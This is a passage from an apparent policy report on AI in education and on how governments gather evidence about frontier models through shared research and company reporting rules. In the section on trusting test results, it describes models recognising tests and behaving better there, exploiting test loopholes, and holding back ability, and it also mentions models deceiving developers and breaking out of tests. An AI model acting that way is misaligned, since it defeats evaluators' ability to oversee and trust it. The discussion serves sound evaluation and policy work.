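### The Turkish maths experiment

The best-known evidence on learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils were in grades 9 to 11 and the experiment took up four 90-minute maths sessions.

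One group practised with GPT Base, a chat window that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the lead researchers' business school, says that teachers contributed to its design and that it guided pupils with hints instead of giving them the answer. The third group had only ordinary resources such as the textbook. All three then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, compared with the textbook group:

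| Group | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks on the test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50.

Pupils can score higher when they practise with an AI tool and then lower on a test without it, because the practice score measures the pupil and the tool together. To solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0, for example, a pupil has to find two numbers that multiply to 6 and add up to 5. A pupil who types the equation into GPT Base can copy down 2 and 3 and get full marks without practising how to find the numbers, which is the skill the exercise was meant to build. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes pupils trying to use GPT-4 as a "crutch".

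GPT Tutor's safeguards removed the harm but added no measurable learning. Its pupils more than doubled their practice scores but did no better on the test than pupils with a textbook. A government that judged these tools by homework marks would have ranked GPT Tutor first, GPT Base second and the textbook last.

This was one school, one subject and a model from 2023, and four sessions can't show what several years of heavy use would do.

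### Why a later trial found the opposite

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some students, chosen at random, could use AI, including a ChatGPT account that ran GPT-4o. All the students then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

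Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also rated their second essays higher. The first test had only five questions, so the initial gain was about a third of a question per student.

The two experiments probably had different results because the students had different reasons to use AI. The undergraduates had to stay for most of an hour however fast they worked, so they gained little by rushing, and those with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. A 15-year-old writing an essay at home has more reason to rush, because finishing early leaves the evening free. The experiments also covered different material. A clear explanation can teach someone how carbon capture works, but learning to solve equations takes practice.

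Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did some of both. Essays from the 9% got better marks at the time, but the advantage was gone a week later. If about half the students had access, this group had only about seven people, so the trial provides little evidence about heavy delegation, which is what schools worry about most.

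Prior knowledge may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, who are closer to schoolchildren in having less prior knowledge.

Other recent research mostly supports the worry about general chatbots but is more favourable to tools built for teaching. According to Digital Watch's summary, *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*, the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* cites research in which general tools improved written work without raising exam performance. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, found a possible role for an AI tutor in maths. But 17 expert human tutors supervised the AI and took responsibility for every exchange, which few schools could afford.

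Teachers can misuse AI as well. FutureEd, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a 2025 trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a Turkish chain of private schools. The draft paper on the trial is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths experiment, thinks that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the quality suffered. A review that covered only pupils' use would miss this.

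PISA covers about 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, far more than any trial, but it can't establish causes. Students who used AI weekly to help them learn did about as well in science as non-users from similar families. Those who used it almost every day or only occasionally did worse. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) raises the possibility of a feedback loop among the heaviest users, in which pupils who have fallen behind rely on a chatbot, learn less and fall further behind.

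The long decline in scores is also weak evidence of AI's effects. OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores in member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, or about a year and a half of learning. Chatbots reached the public only in late 2022, so they can't explain the first seven years. Scores fell especially steeply after that, which could reflect harm from AI but could also reflect the after-effects of school closures.

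### Marks that no longer show who can do the work

Employers and universities use grades to judge what a person can do. Contractor and Reyes's trial suggests how AI could make that harder. Graders gave better marks to the first essays of students who were allowed AI, and a detector flagged a larger share of their text as machine-written, so the marks partly reflected the AI's work.

Officials could track this through the gap between coursework and supervised exam marks in the same subject. If pupils averaged 65% on history coursework and 60% in the exam in 2022, then 76% and 59% in 2027, the gap would have grown from 5 points to 17. Other changes, such as a harder exam, could also widen the gap, so officials should look at several subjects and check whether it widened most where pupils did the coursework at home.

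If it did, exam boards could put more of the marks into supervised work, or ask pupils a few questions about what they handed in. The drawback of supervised work is that pupils can't do a six-week research project in an exam hall. Education Ministers Meeting's *Communiqué* (2026) records that Australia's education ministers asked in July for advice on whether pupils should take the national writing test with pen and paper. Their stated reason was evidence about screens and children's cognitive development, but a paper test would also prevent pupils from using AI.

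### Chatbots and children

The most serious harm to children from AI may arise outside schoolwork. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

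Lawsuits can reveal how a harm happened, and they may force a company to hand over its records, but they can't show how common the harm is. To estimate that, a government could count the cases in which school staff reported a concern about a child and a chatbot. The count would probably rise in the first few years because staff had learned to ask, so researchers could also set up accounts as 13-year-olds, send the same messages about self-harm or loneliness to the most popular chatbots each year, and count how many replies point the child to a person who can help.

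In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for AI in schools. A product for pupils should look for signs of distress, such as a mention of self-harm or a sudden increase in night-time use. If it finds any, it should direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the staff member responsible for child protection. It should not flatter pupils, try to build a personal relationship with them or keep them talking when they want to stop.

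These demands are sensible, but they apply only to products for use in education, and a lonely teenager is more likely to confide in a general chatbot on a phone. A pupil who knows that the school's chatbot reports worrying messages to a teacher may also choose to confide in one that doesn't. The yearly test messages should therefore go to general chatbots as well as school products.

### Unequal access

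The PISA results show that frequent users of AI tend to come from richer families and non-users from poorer ones, which partly supports the idea that poorer pupils lose out because they have less access to AI. But non-users also tend to score higher than pupils who use AI for specific tasks such as drafting or summarising, so it isn't clear that more time with chatbots would help poorer pupils.

Teaching may matter more. About six in ten students said their lessons had required them to judge the quality of information produced by AI. Poorer students were less likely to say so, which shows that schools are providing these lessons unevenly. Frequent AI users who had such lessons did slightly better in science than non-users. This is weak evidence that the lessons work, because the overall link between the lessons and scores disappears once the OECD accounts for the backgrounds of students and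 schools.

Reviewers should publish the scores of rich and poor pupils separately as well as the gap between them. In PISA 2025, richer pupils scored 85 points higher in science than poorer pupils, a smaller gap than in 2022. The gap narrowed largely because richer pupils' scores fell, so ministers should not count it as a success.

### Reviews that already exist

Australia has come closest to a yearly review of AI in schools. Education ministers published a national framework in October 2023, and Education Matters' *Federal Government releases first AI framework for schools* reported that it would be reviewed at least every 12 months. Ministers didn't endorse the first review until June 2025, 20 months after publication. The Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* concludes that the framework was sound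 and had correctly anticipated problems such as the growth of deepfakes. It mentions no changes to the framework's text. The taskforce that carried out the review had also consulted on the draft framework, so it was assessing its own work.

The taskforce also promised a 2025 review, but the framework's official page, the Australian Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools*, lists only the 2024 review. Australian pupils have since recorded their worst results yet in a national test of digital literacy. The federal education minister, Jason Clare, asked a research body to find out why and said the bigger question was what AI was doing to learning (The Australia Today's *Australian students record worst-ever digital literacy results despite growing AI use*). In July 2026 ministers agreed to discuss AI in schools at their October meeting, though they would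 have had little local evidence to draw on. The University of Sydney's *Australia lacks evidence on GenAI in schools, landmark global review finds* (2026) describes a review of 271 studies from more than 45 countries, very few of which were useful for Australian decisions.

England revised its rules more thoroughly. The first edition, *Generative AI* (2025), came out in January 2025 and set "expectations" on matters such as harmful content and privacy. Before revising it, officials interviewed more experts and held discussions in schools with over 1,000 pupils, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides about the standards. The January 2026 edition added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

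The new standards on cognitive development closely resemble the design of GPT Tutor. A product should start with hints, show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt, and tell teachers how often pupils ask it to do the work for them. This is a reasonable response to the Turkish evidence, which also suggests that it will do more to prevent harm than to improve learning. The department says it may add to the standards as research appears, which is a looser commitment than setting a yearly date.

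PISA is the most rigorous of these exercises and the slowest. The 2025 round was the first to include questions about how students use AI for schoolwork, and it added a new test of how well they learn with digital tools. The full results of that test are due in May 2027, about two years after students sat it, and the next round is in 2029. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, publishes its *Global Education Monitoring Report* more often, but the theme changes. The 2023 edition was about technology and the next was about school leadership, so the series doesn't track AI over time.

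### A minimal yearly review

A government could fill most of the gaps with four pieces of work, of which a repeated test without AI is the most important. Suppose officials test 30 pupils of the same age in each of 200 schools every year, in reading, writing and maths. They should go back to the same schools, because this makes changes much easier to detect. Let V be the share of the variation in pupils' scores that comes from differences between schools, and r the correlation between a school's average in one year and the next. The margin of error on the change between two years is then

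margin = 1.96 × √(2 × [V(1 − r)/200 + (1 − V)/6,000])

The margin is in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. With plausible but invented values of 0.2 for V and 0.8 for r, the margin is about 0.05. If officials picked new schools each year, r would be zero and the margin would be about 0.09.

A standard deviation in PISA is roughly 100 points, so reading scores have fallen by about 0.03 standard deviations a year since 2015. The test would need about two years to detect a decline at that rate. Within a single year, it would detect a change as large as the 0.21 that Contractor and Reyes found after a week.

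A fall in scores wouldn't show that AI caused it. To find out, officials could randomly assign classes to do half a term's maths practice with a current chatbot, a tutor version of it or no AI, then compare their scores on the same test. This would repeat the Turkish experiment every year with new models. Parents would have to agree, and teachers could reteach the material to any group that did badly.

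The second piece is a survey of how pupils and teachers use AI, with the same wording every time, because a small change can ruin the comparison. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 54% of American teenagers had used a chatbot for schoolwork, compared with 26% in 2024. But the earlier question was only about ChatGPT, so some of the increase may come from pupils who used other chatbots.

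The third is a count of serious incidents. Schools already record concerns about children's safety, so they would only need to add whether AI was involved and, if so, which product.

Finally, testers would ask the ten products that pupils use most, including general chatbots, for help with the same 50 homework problems. They would record how many problems each product solved outright before the user had tried anything. They could do this in a week and repeat it whenever a company changed its model.

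### Does this belong in a review of frontier AI?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that ordinary education policy can handle these risks. Education departments already test pupils and set the rules for coursework, and they have dealt with calculators and phones without a national risk review. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pooled many studies of university students, found no significant difference in learning between older and newer versions of ChatGPT. If better models make no difference to learning, the sceptic could argue, there is little reason to tie a review of schools to frontier AI.

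The sceptic is right about most of the work. The education department should run the tests and be responsible for the results, and decisions about phones or teacher training don't belong in a review of AI risk.

The evidence on model versions is less convincing. The researchers suggest that the tasks in these studies rarely needed more than the older models could already do. Once a chatbot can solve the homework, a more capable one makes little difference. A new kind of ability could make a larger difference. The chatbots in these studies answered questions, whereas an AI agent might log in to a school's website, complete a term's assignments in something like the pupil's own style and hand them in over several weeks.

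Pupils had chatbots at home before most schools had a policy on them, and education departments have been catching up since. In England, a report covered in *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) calls for a rapid response unit on AI inside the Department for Education. It also recommends that inspectors mark schools down for having a weak AI strategy, which seems premature when researchers still disagree about which uses help.

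A unit like that would need early warning of what new models can do, and a frontier AI review could supply it. If government testers found in March that a model could complete a whole coursework project unaided, exam boards would have time to change the rules before pupils started their projects in September.

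## Drawing on shared research

A government can get early warning of what new models can do without running every test itself. Scientists from dozens of countries review the evidence together, and several governments test models jointly and publish what they learn. Most governments have little choice but to use this work. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

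The third premise of the case for periodic reviews is that government can get good enough evidence. Shared research provides much of the evidence about models, but very little about the country that uses them.

### The main shared sources

The International AI Safety Report is the most thorough source of shared research. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with contributions from over 100 experts. Outside specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society groups comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The report makes no policy recommendations.

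This edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A security official loses little from the change, but a health official who wants to know whether AI tools work worse for some patients now has to look elsewhere.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition came out two months before a model first completed AISI's simulated attack, and time horizons have probably grown about sevenfold since publication. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl recognised this problem early and explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were adding short updates between editions. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management.

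UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, is based on the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems over two years, in areas that included hacking, chemistry and biology. Its testers found a general way around one model's safety rules in minutes, but needed several hours for a later generation. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report as a regular publication. AISI also publishes individual results as they come in, including those for Zero Energy.

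*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out which research problems most need solving. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of both American and Chinese developers. The document doesn't rate risks, but reviewers can use it to spot weak evidence. If experts list better tests of an AI ability as an urgent need, a minister should be wary of a confident figure for that ability.

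The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government testing bodies. It ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025 and finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

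The UN panel, the newest source, has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel to publish its first full report in 2027 and briefs on single themes as needed. The panel covers health and education, but its mandate excludes military AI.

| Source | Government backing | Timetable | Least useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK commissions it; 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers | Yearly, with short updates | Bias and privacy |
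| Frontier AI Trends Report | The UK | First edition December 2025, more intended | How hospitals and schools use models |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore hosts it; contributors speak for themselves | 2025 and 2026 | Estimates of risk |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Occasional joint tests and guides | Interpreting results |
| UN panel | The General Assembly appointed its members, by 117 votes to 2 | Yearly, with briefs | Military uses |

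Governments nominated advisers to the Safety Report, but the advisers gave only technical feedback, so a country hasn't agreed to the report's conclusions by nominating one.

The United States is not on the list of nominating countries, although it backed the first edition. It also voted against the UN panel's membership, along with Paraguay, and called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States belongs to the network of institutes, but UK AISI doesn't list it as a participant in the third joint test. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't want transnational bodies to set the rules.

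This has done little harm to the quality of the Safety Report, because American academics helped write it and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed drafts. It matters more for future evidence, because the American government can affect which foreign testers get access to the leading models.

### How far to trust a test result

Most shared findings about models start with a test, and tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. A model will score too high if its training data included the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. It will score too low if the testers use poor prompts or give it too few tools. The network's guide calls bringing out a model's real abilities "elicitation" and warns that testers who neglect it may badly misjudge the model. Some tests are also now so easy that every strong model gets nearly full marks.

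A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in tests, and that dangerous abilities could therefore escape notice before release. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks. It recognises 80% of tests as tests, and in those it behaves perfectly. Testers would then see

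observed rate = 10% × (1 − 0.8) = 2%

and think the model five times as reliable as it is. They couldn't correct the figure, because they wouldn't know that the model had recognised 80% of the tests.

One remedy is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works only if the written reasoning matches how the model reached its answer, and models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing anything out. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit and monitor. Another remedy is to use software that looks for cheating, but such software misses some cases, so UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum.

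Tests are still worth running, but they are better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into an unfamiliar network has that ability, provided the testers have checked that it didn't exploit a fault in the test. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or held back. Reviewers should therefore raise a risk rating quickly when a test reveals a danger, but require several reassuring results of different kinds before lowering one.

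### Five questions to ask about a shared finding

A review team can put every borrowed finding through the same questions and keep the answers with the rating:

1. Which model did the researchers study, and when? If a stronger one has come out since, the finding may be a minimum.
2. What were the test conditions? The team should note which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the tasks were new to it.
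3. Does the result transfer to local systems and languages?
4. Who disagrees, and do they have different evidence or only a different opinion?
5. What local evidence is missing?

Reviewers need to think most carefully about whether a result from one country applies in another. Findings about what a model can do usually transfer well, because a downloaded model is the same file everywhere, but findings about its effects often don't. The UN panel cites American research that found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, and Danish research that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Benefits may not transfer either. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, but it saved patients' sight because clinics were already there to treat them.

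According to the panel, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, and machine translation into it has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital there would learn very little from a safety test conducted in English.

### One finding, worked through

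A country of ten million people might have its own language and public hospitals but no testing institute. Its officials could learn from the Singapore Consensus that open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. This gap matters to them because criminals could download an open model as capable as the two closed models that broke into Zero Energy.

The estimate dates from July 2026 and describes open models in general. Applied to AISI's December result, it suggests that a downloadable model could match the two closed ones between March and December 2027. That period should start somewhat earlier, because the companies finished their models before AISI published its results.

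The estimate is weak partly because it comes from common benchmarks, which may not predict how a model handles an attack lasting many hours. Casper and Mindermann say that the gap varies between capabilities. Developers may also have tuned their open models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look too small.

Capability also differs widely between the two ends of the range. At METR's rate of doubling, a model three months behind the leader has a time horizon a little over half as long, while a model 12 months behind has one a tenth as long. If the leader manages 27-hour tasks, the open model's time horizon could be anywhere from about 15 hours to under three.

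The officials can expect the ability to transfer fairly well, because their hospitals run much the same commercial software as hospitals elsewhere. One exception is writing fake emails that trick employees into giving up passwords, because a model that writes the local language badly will be less convincing, at least for now.

The officials then look for disagreement. In November 2025, Bengio had put the gap at less than a year, which seems to confirm the estimate. But Mindermann worked on both the Safety Report and the Consensus, and the two may rely on the same benchmarks. The officials should therefore count them together as only slightly more than one independent source.

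What they can't find in any foreign report is how many of their hospitals have someone watching the network at night, and how long it would take to arrange this for the rest. Suppose a survey shows that most have nobody and that buying the service takes nine months. If every gap between 3 and 12 months is equally likely, the chance that a capable open model arrives before the service does is

(9 − 3) / (12 − 3) = 67%

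The officials could therefore write that such a model is more likely than not to appear before the hospitals are ready, record low confidence in the date, and advise the minister to start buying now. That advice would stay the same even if the date were off by several months. They could reach it with a week or two of reading and a survey, without testing any models.

### What a country has to find out for itself

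Nobody abroad keeps a list of which models another country's hospitals, schools and agencies use. The hospitals may not know either, because a ward might buy software that writes up doctors' notes and the supplier might later switch models without telling anyone. Officials therefore have to ask suppliers as well as buyers which models are in use.

Information about local weak points is just as hard to get from shared research. If a government discovers that one company stores the records of half its hospitals, it will probably keep this quiet because publishing it would help an attacker. Other governments do the same, so reviewers can't read about other countries' most serious weaknesses.

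Incident records would help, but few countries keep good ones. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how ready 24 countries were to manage frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it would have missed any secret arrangements, though these would be of little use to schools that want to report problems.

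Intelligence is a partial exception because allies do pass on warnings, but they choose what to share and usually forbid publication. A minister may learn that a group is interested in attacking hospitals without learning how the ally knows, which makes the warning hard to assess. Some official methods are also unavailable, such as the thresholds in the White House's unpublished framework.

### When everyone relies on the same few people

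The shared sources are less independent of one another than their titles suggest. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper and Mindermann both worked on the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites it several times. IISD, a sustainable development think tank, notes that the Safety Report's secretariat is within AISI. The UK also coordinates the network of institutes, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

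There is nothing sinister in this. The field is small, and these people know it well. But when their reports agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from strangers. Suppose each of two reports has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. If the two teams work separately, the chance that both miss it is 1%. If the second team simply repeats the first half the time, the chance is

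0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

Ten governments that copy the same report will make no more mistakes on average than ten that use separate reports of equal quality. But they will make the same mistakes at the same time, so none of them will be in a position to warn or help the others.

A review team can reduce this danger by marking every rating that depends on a single shared source and by reading at least one assessment from a largely different group. One example is the work by Qiao and colleagues, part of an annual series from the World Internet Conference, with a writing group based mostly in Beijing and many contributors from Chinese companies. Qiao and colleagues regard criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and think that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. There is some overlap between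 the groups, as at least two contributors also worked on the Singapore Consensus. The series also leaves out military AI, so it does not fill that gap in the UN panel's coverage.

### Relying on others, building an institute or pooling one

Relying on shared research is the cheapest option. A handful of officials can follow the main sources and assess each important finding using the five questions. This will give them most of the available evidence on what models can do, usually some months late. The main difficulty is that they can't choose what gets studied, and no foreign institute is likely to check, for example, whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Latvian.

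Building an institute solves that problem, but it is slow and expensive. Zero Energy alone took AISI five months. The UN panel notes that realistic test environments cost more than a quiz and that few organisations have invested enough in them. It also finds that most governments in advanced economies lack technical staff, so a new institute would compete for very few people. Companies would have little reason to give a small country early access to their models, and the institute could end up repeating other people's tests on models that anyone can buy. Building one makes most sense for a country that has a frontier developer or needs to test models against secrets it can't share.

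The third choice is for several countries to share an institute. The UN panel mentions regional safety institutes as one way to build capacity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes shows how countries could divide the work. Its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and the UK led the joint test on languages. Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the EU also took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cyber security part of the later test of AI agents.

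Joint testing also catches errors that one institute would struggle to find alone. In its pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested a model on two software platforms and discussed how differences in method affected the results. An institute that always uses its own method may never learn that a surprising score came from the method rather than the model.

Pooling would also ease the shortage of staff. Eight countries that each lent five specialists would have 40, enough for separate teams on hacking, biology and languages, whereas five people could barely cover one of these subjects. The members would have to agree on what to test first, and their intelligence agencies would withhold some information. As with other shared sources, a pooled institute's errors would reach every member, so it should publish its test conditions and let any member rerun a test. Countries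 that aren't ready for this could start with an agreement between two institutes, such as the one UK AISI made with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings.

Most mid-sized countries would probably do best to share an institute for expensive tests and keep a small team at home for local ones. France's institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, recommends that evaluators with few resources first settle which decision a test will inform, then start with light tests and go further only if they find something.

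Suppose a health department has to decide whether to recommend a chatbot to patients. Its team could write 200 requests that the chatbot ought to refuse, such as requests for a dangerous dose of a medicine, and send each in English and in the local language. If the chatbot refused 90% in English and 80% in the local language, the margin of error on the difference would be

margin = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = about 7 percentage points

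The 10-point gap is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The department could send the failures to the developer, hold back its recommendation until a repeat test went better, and pass the requests on to other countries whose patients speak the same language.

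## Access to company evidence and the duty to act on findings

Any health department can test a chatbot that is on sale, but it can't test a model that a company has not released or read the logs of an AI agent that broke its instructions. Only the companies have that evidence, which shows what hospitals and banks may face in a few months. The third premise of the case for reviews, that government can get good enough evidence, therefore depends partly on what companies hand over.

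### What Britain gets by asking

AISI relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, with mixed results. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which MPs found that AISI, then new, had failed to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. Access has improved since then. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that AISI may now need the US government's cooperation as well as the companies'.

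In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that a company that cooperates only by choice can still release a model without letting officials test it first, keep an incident to itself, or do nothing when officials disagree with it about a model's safety. If AISI thought a model's safeguards were too weak and the company disagreed, AISI could argue its case or publish its results, but it could not order a change because it is not a regulator.

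The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and half of them concern evidence:

| What is missing | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Evidence for reviewers | Legal powers to get access to models; independent checks on companies' safety claims; safety evidence before release; compulsory incident reports; protection for whistleblowers |
| Standards and powers for ministers | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds; a power to restrict or halt deployment |
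| Duties on companies | Controls on training, containment and internal use; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; liability and redress |

Whistleblower protection belongs in the first row because reviewers can only request a document if they know it exists. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and put their evidence straight to a panel from four leading developers (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Former employees see only part of a company and may have a grievance, so their evidence works better for raising questions than for setting ratings.

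### What California and the EU require

California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can set another "reasonable schedule", according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Quarterly summaries would be frequent enough for a yearly review, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary, so officials learn its conclusions without seeing the tests.

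Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. The National Law Review summarises it as covering stolen model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls. No one is known to have been hurt when models broke out of their tests in the summer, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) calls for advice on extending the definition to loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones.

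A foreign government would see very little of this information. The law lets California share incident reports with its legislature, governor and state agencies and with the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments (Counsel Stack). The reports are exempt from public records requests, and even legislators may receive versions without details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From January 2027 the state must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. So few companies are large enough to file that officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

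The EU requires more through its AI Act, which places legal duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks before selling the model, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must send a first incident report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines.

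| Evidence | UK | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Voluntary access | No duty to let officials test them | Report before sale; Commission can demand access |
| Internal use | Voluntary | Summary every three months by default | Little until the company prepares to sell the model |
| Serious incidents | No general duty on AI developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
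| Near misses | Voluntary | Mostly outside the definition | Mainly as background to a serious incident |

Both sets of rules are mainly about catastrophes, so they are less useful to reviewers of health and education. OpenAI could probably estimate how many people asked ChatGPT about chest pain last month, and how many pupils asked it for a finished essay. A health or education minister would learn more from these totals than from another framework document, and publishing them would not reveal anyone's conversations. A government could ask for them now, or require them in its contracts with AI suppliers.

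California's rules could soon become stricter or disappear. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory independent testing, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of these is law yet. The state has passed a law to certify independent verifiers, but its agencies have until May 2027 to publish the criteria.

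A House draft bill would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A review that depended on California's reports could therefore lose them, along with those from New York and Illinois, which have passed similar laws.

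### The case against compulsion

Opponents of compulsory reporting worry about its cost, the danger of leaks and the loss of companies' cooperation.

Cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. If six companies each filed four summaries a year, they would produce 24 documents, mostly based on work they already do. Independent inspectors in every laboratory would cost far more, and a small company might not be able to afford them. The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as SB 53 does with its heaviest duties, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power could also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, according to the State of California's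 *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Leaks are a more serious worry. A government office that collected every developer's unfixed security flaws would be an excellent target for spies, and governments do lose secrets. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people. California's law limits access to the internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. For the most sensitive material, it is safer for officials to read it on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions. But those conclusions are hard to recheck a year later, so the company should have to preserve the files.

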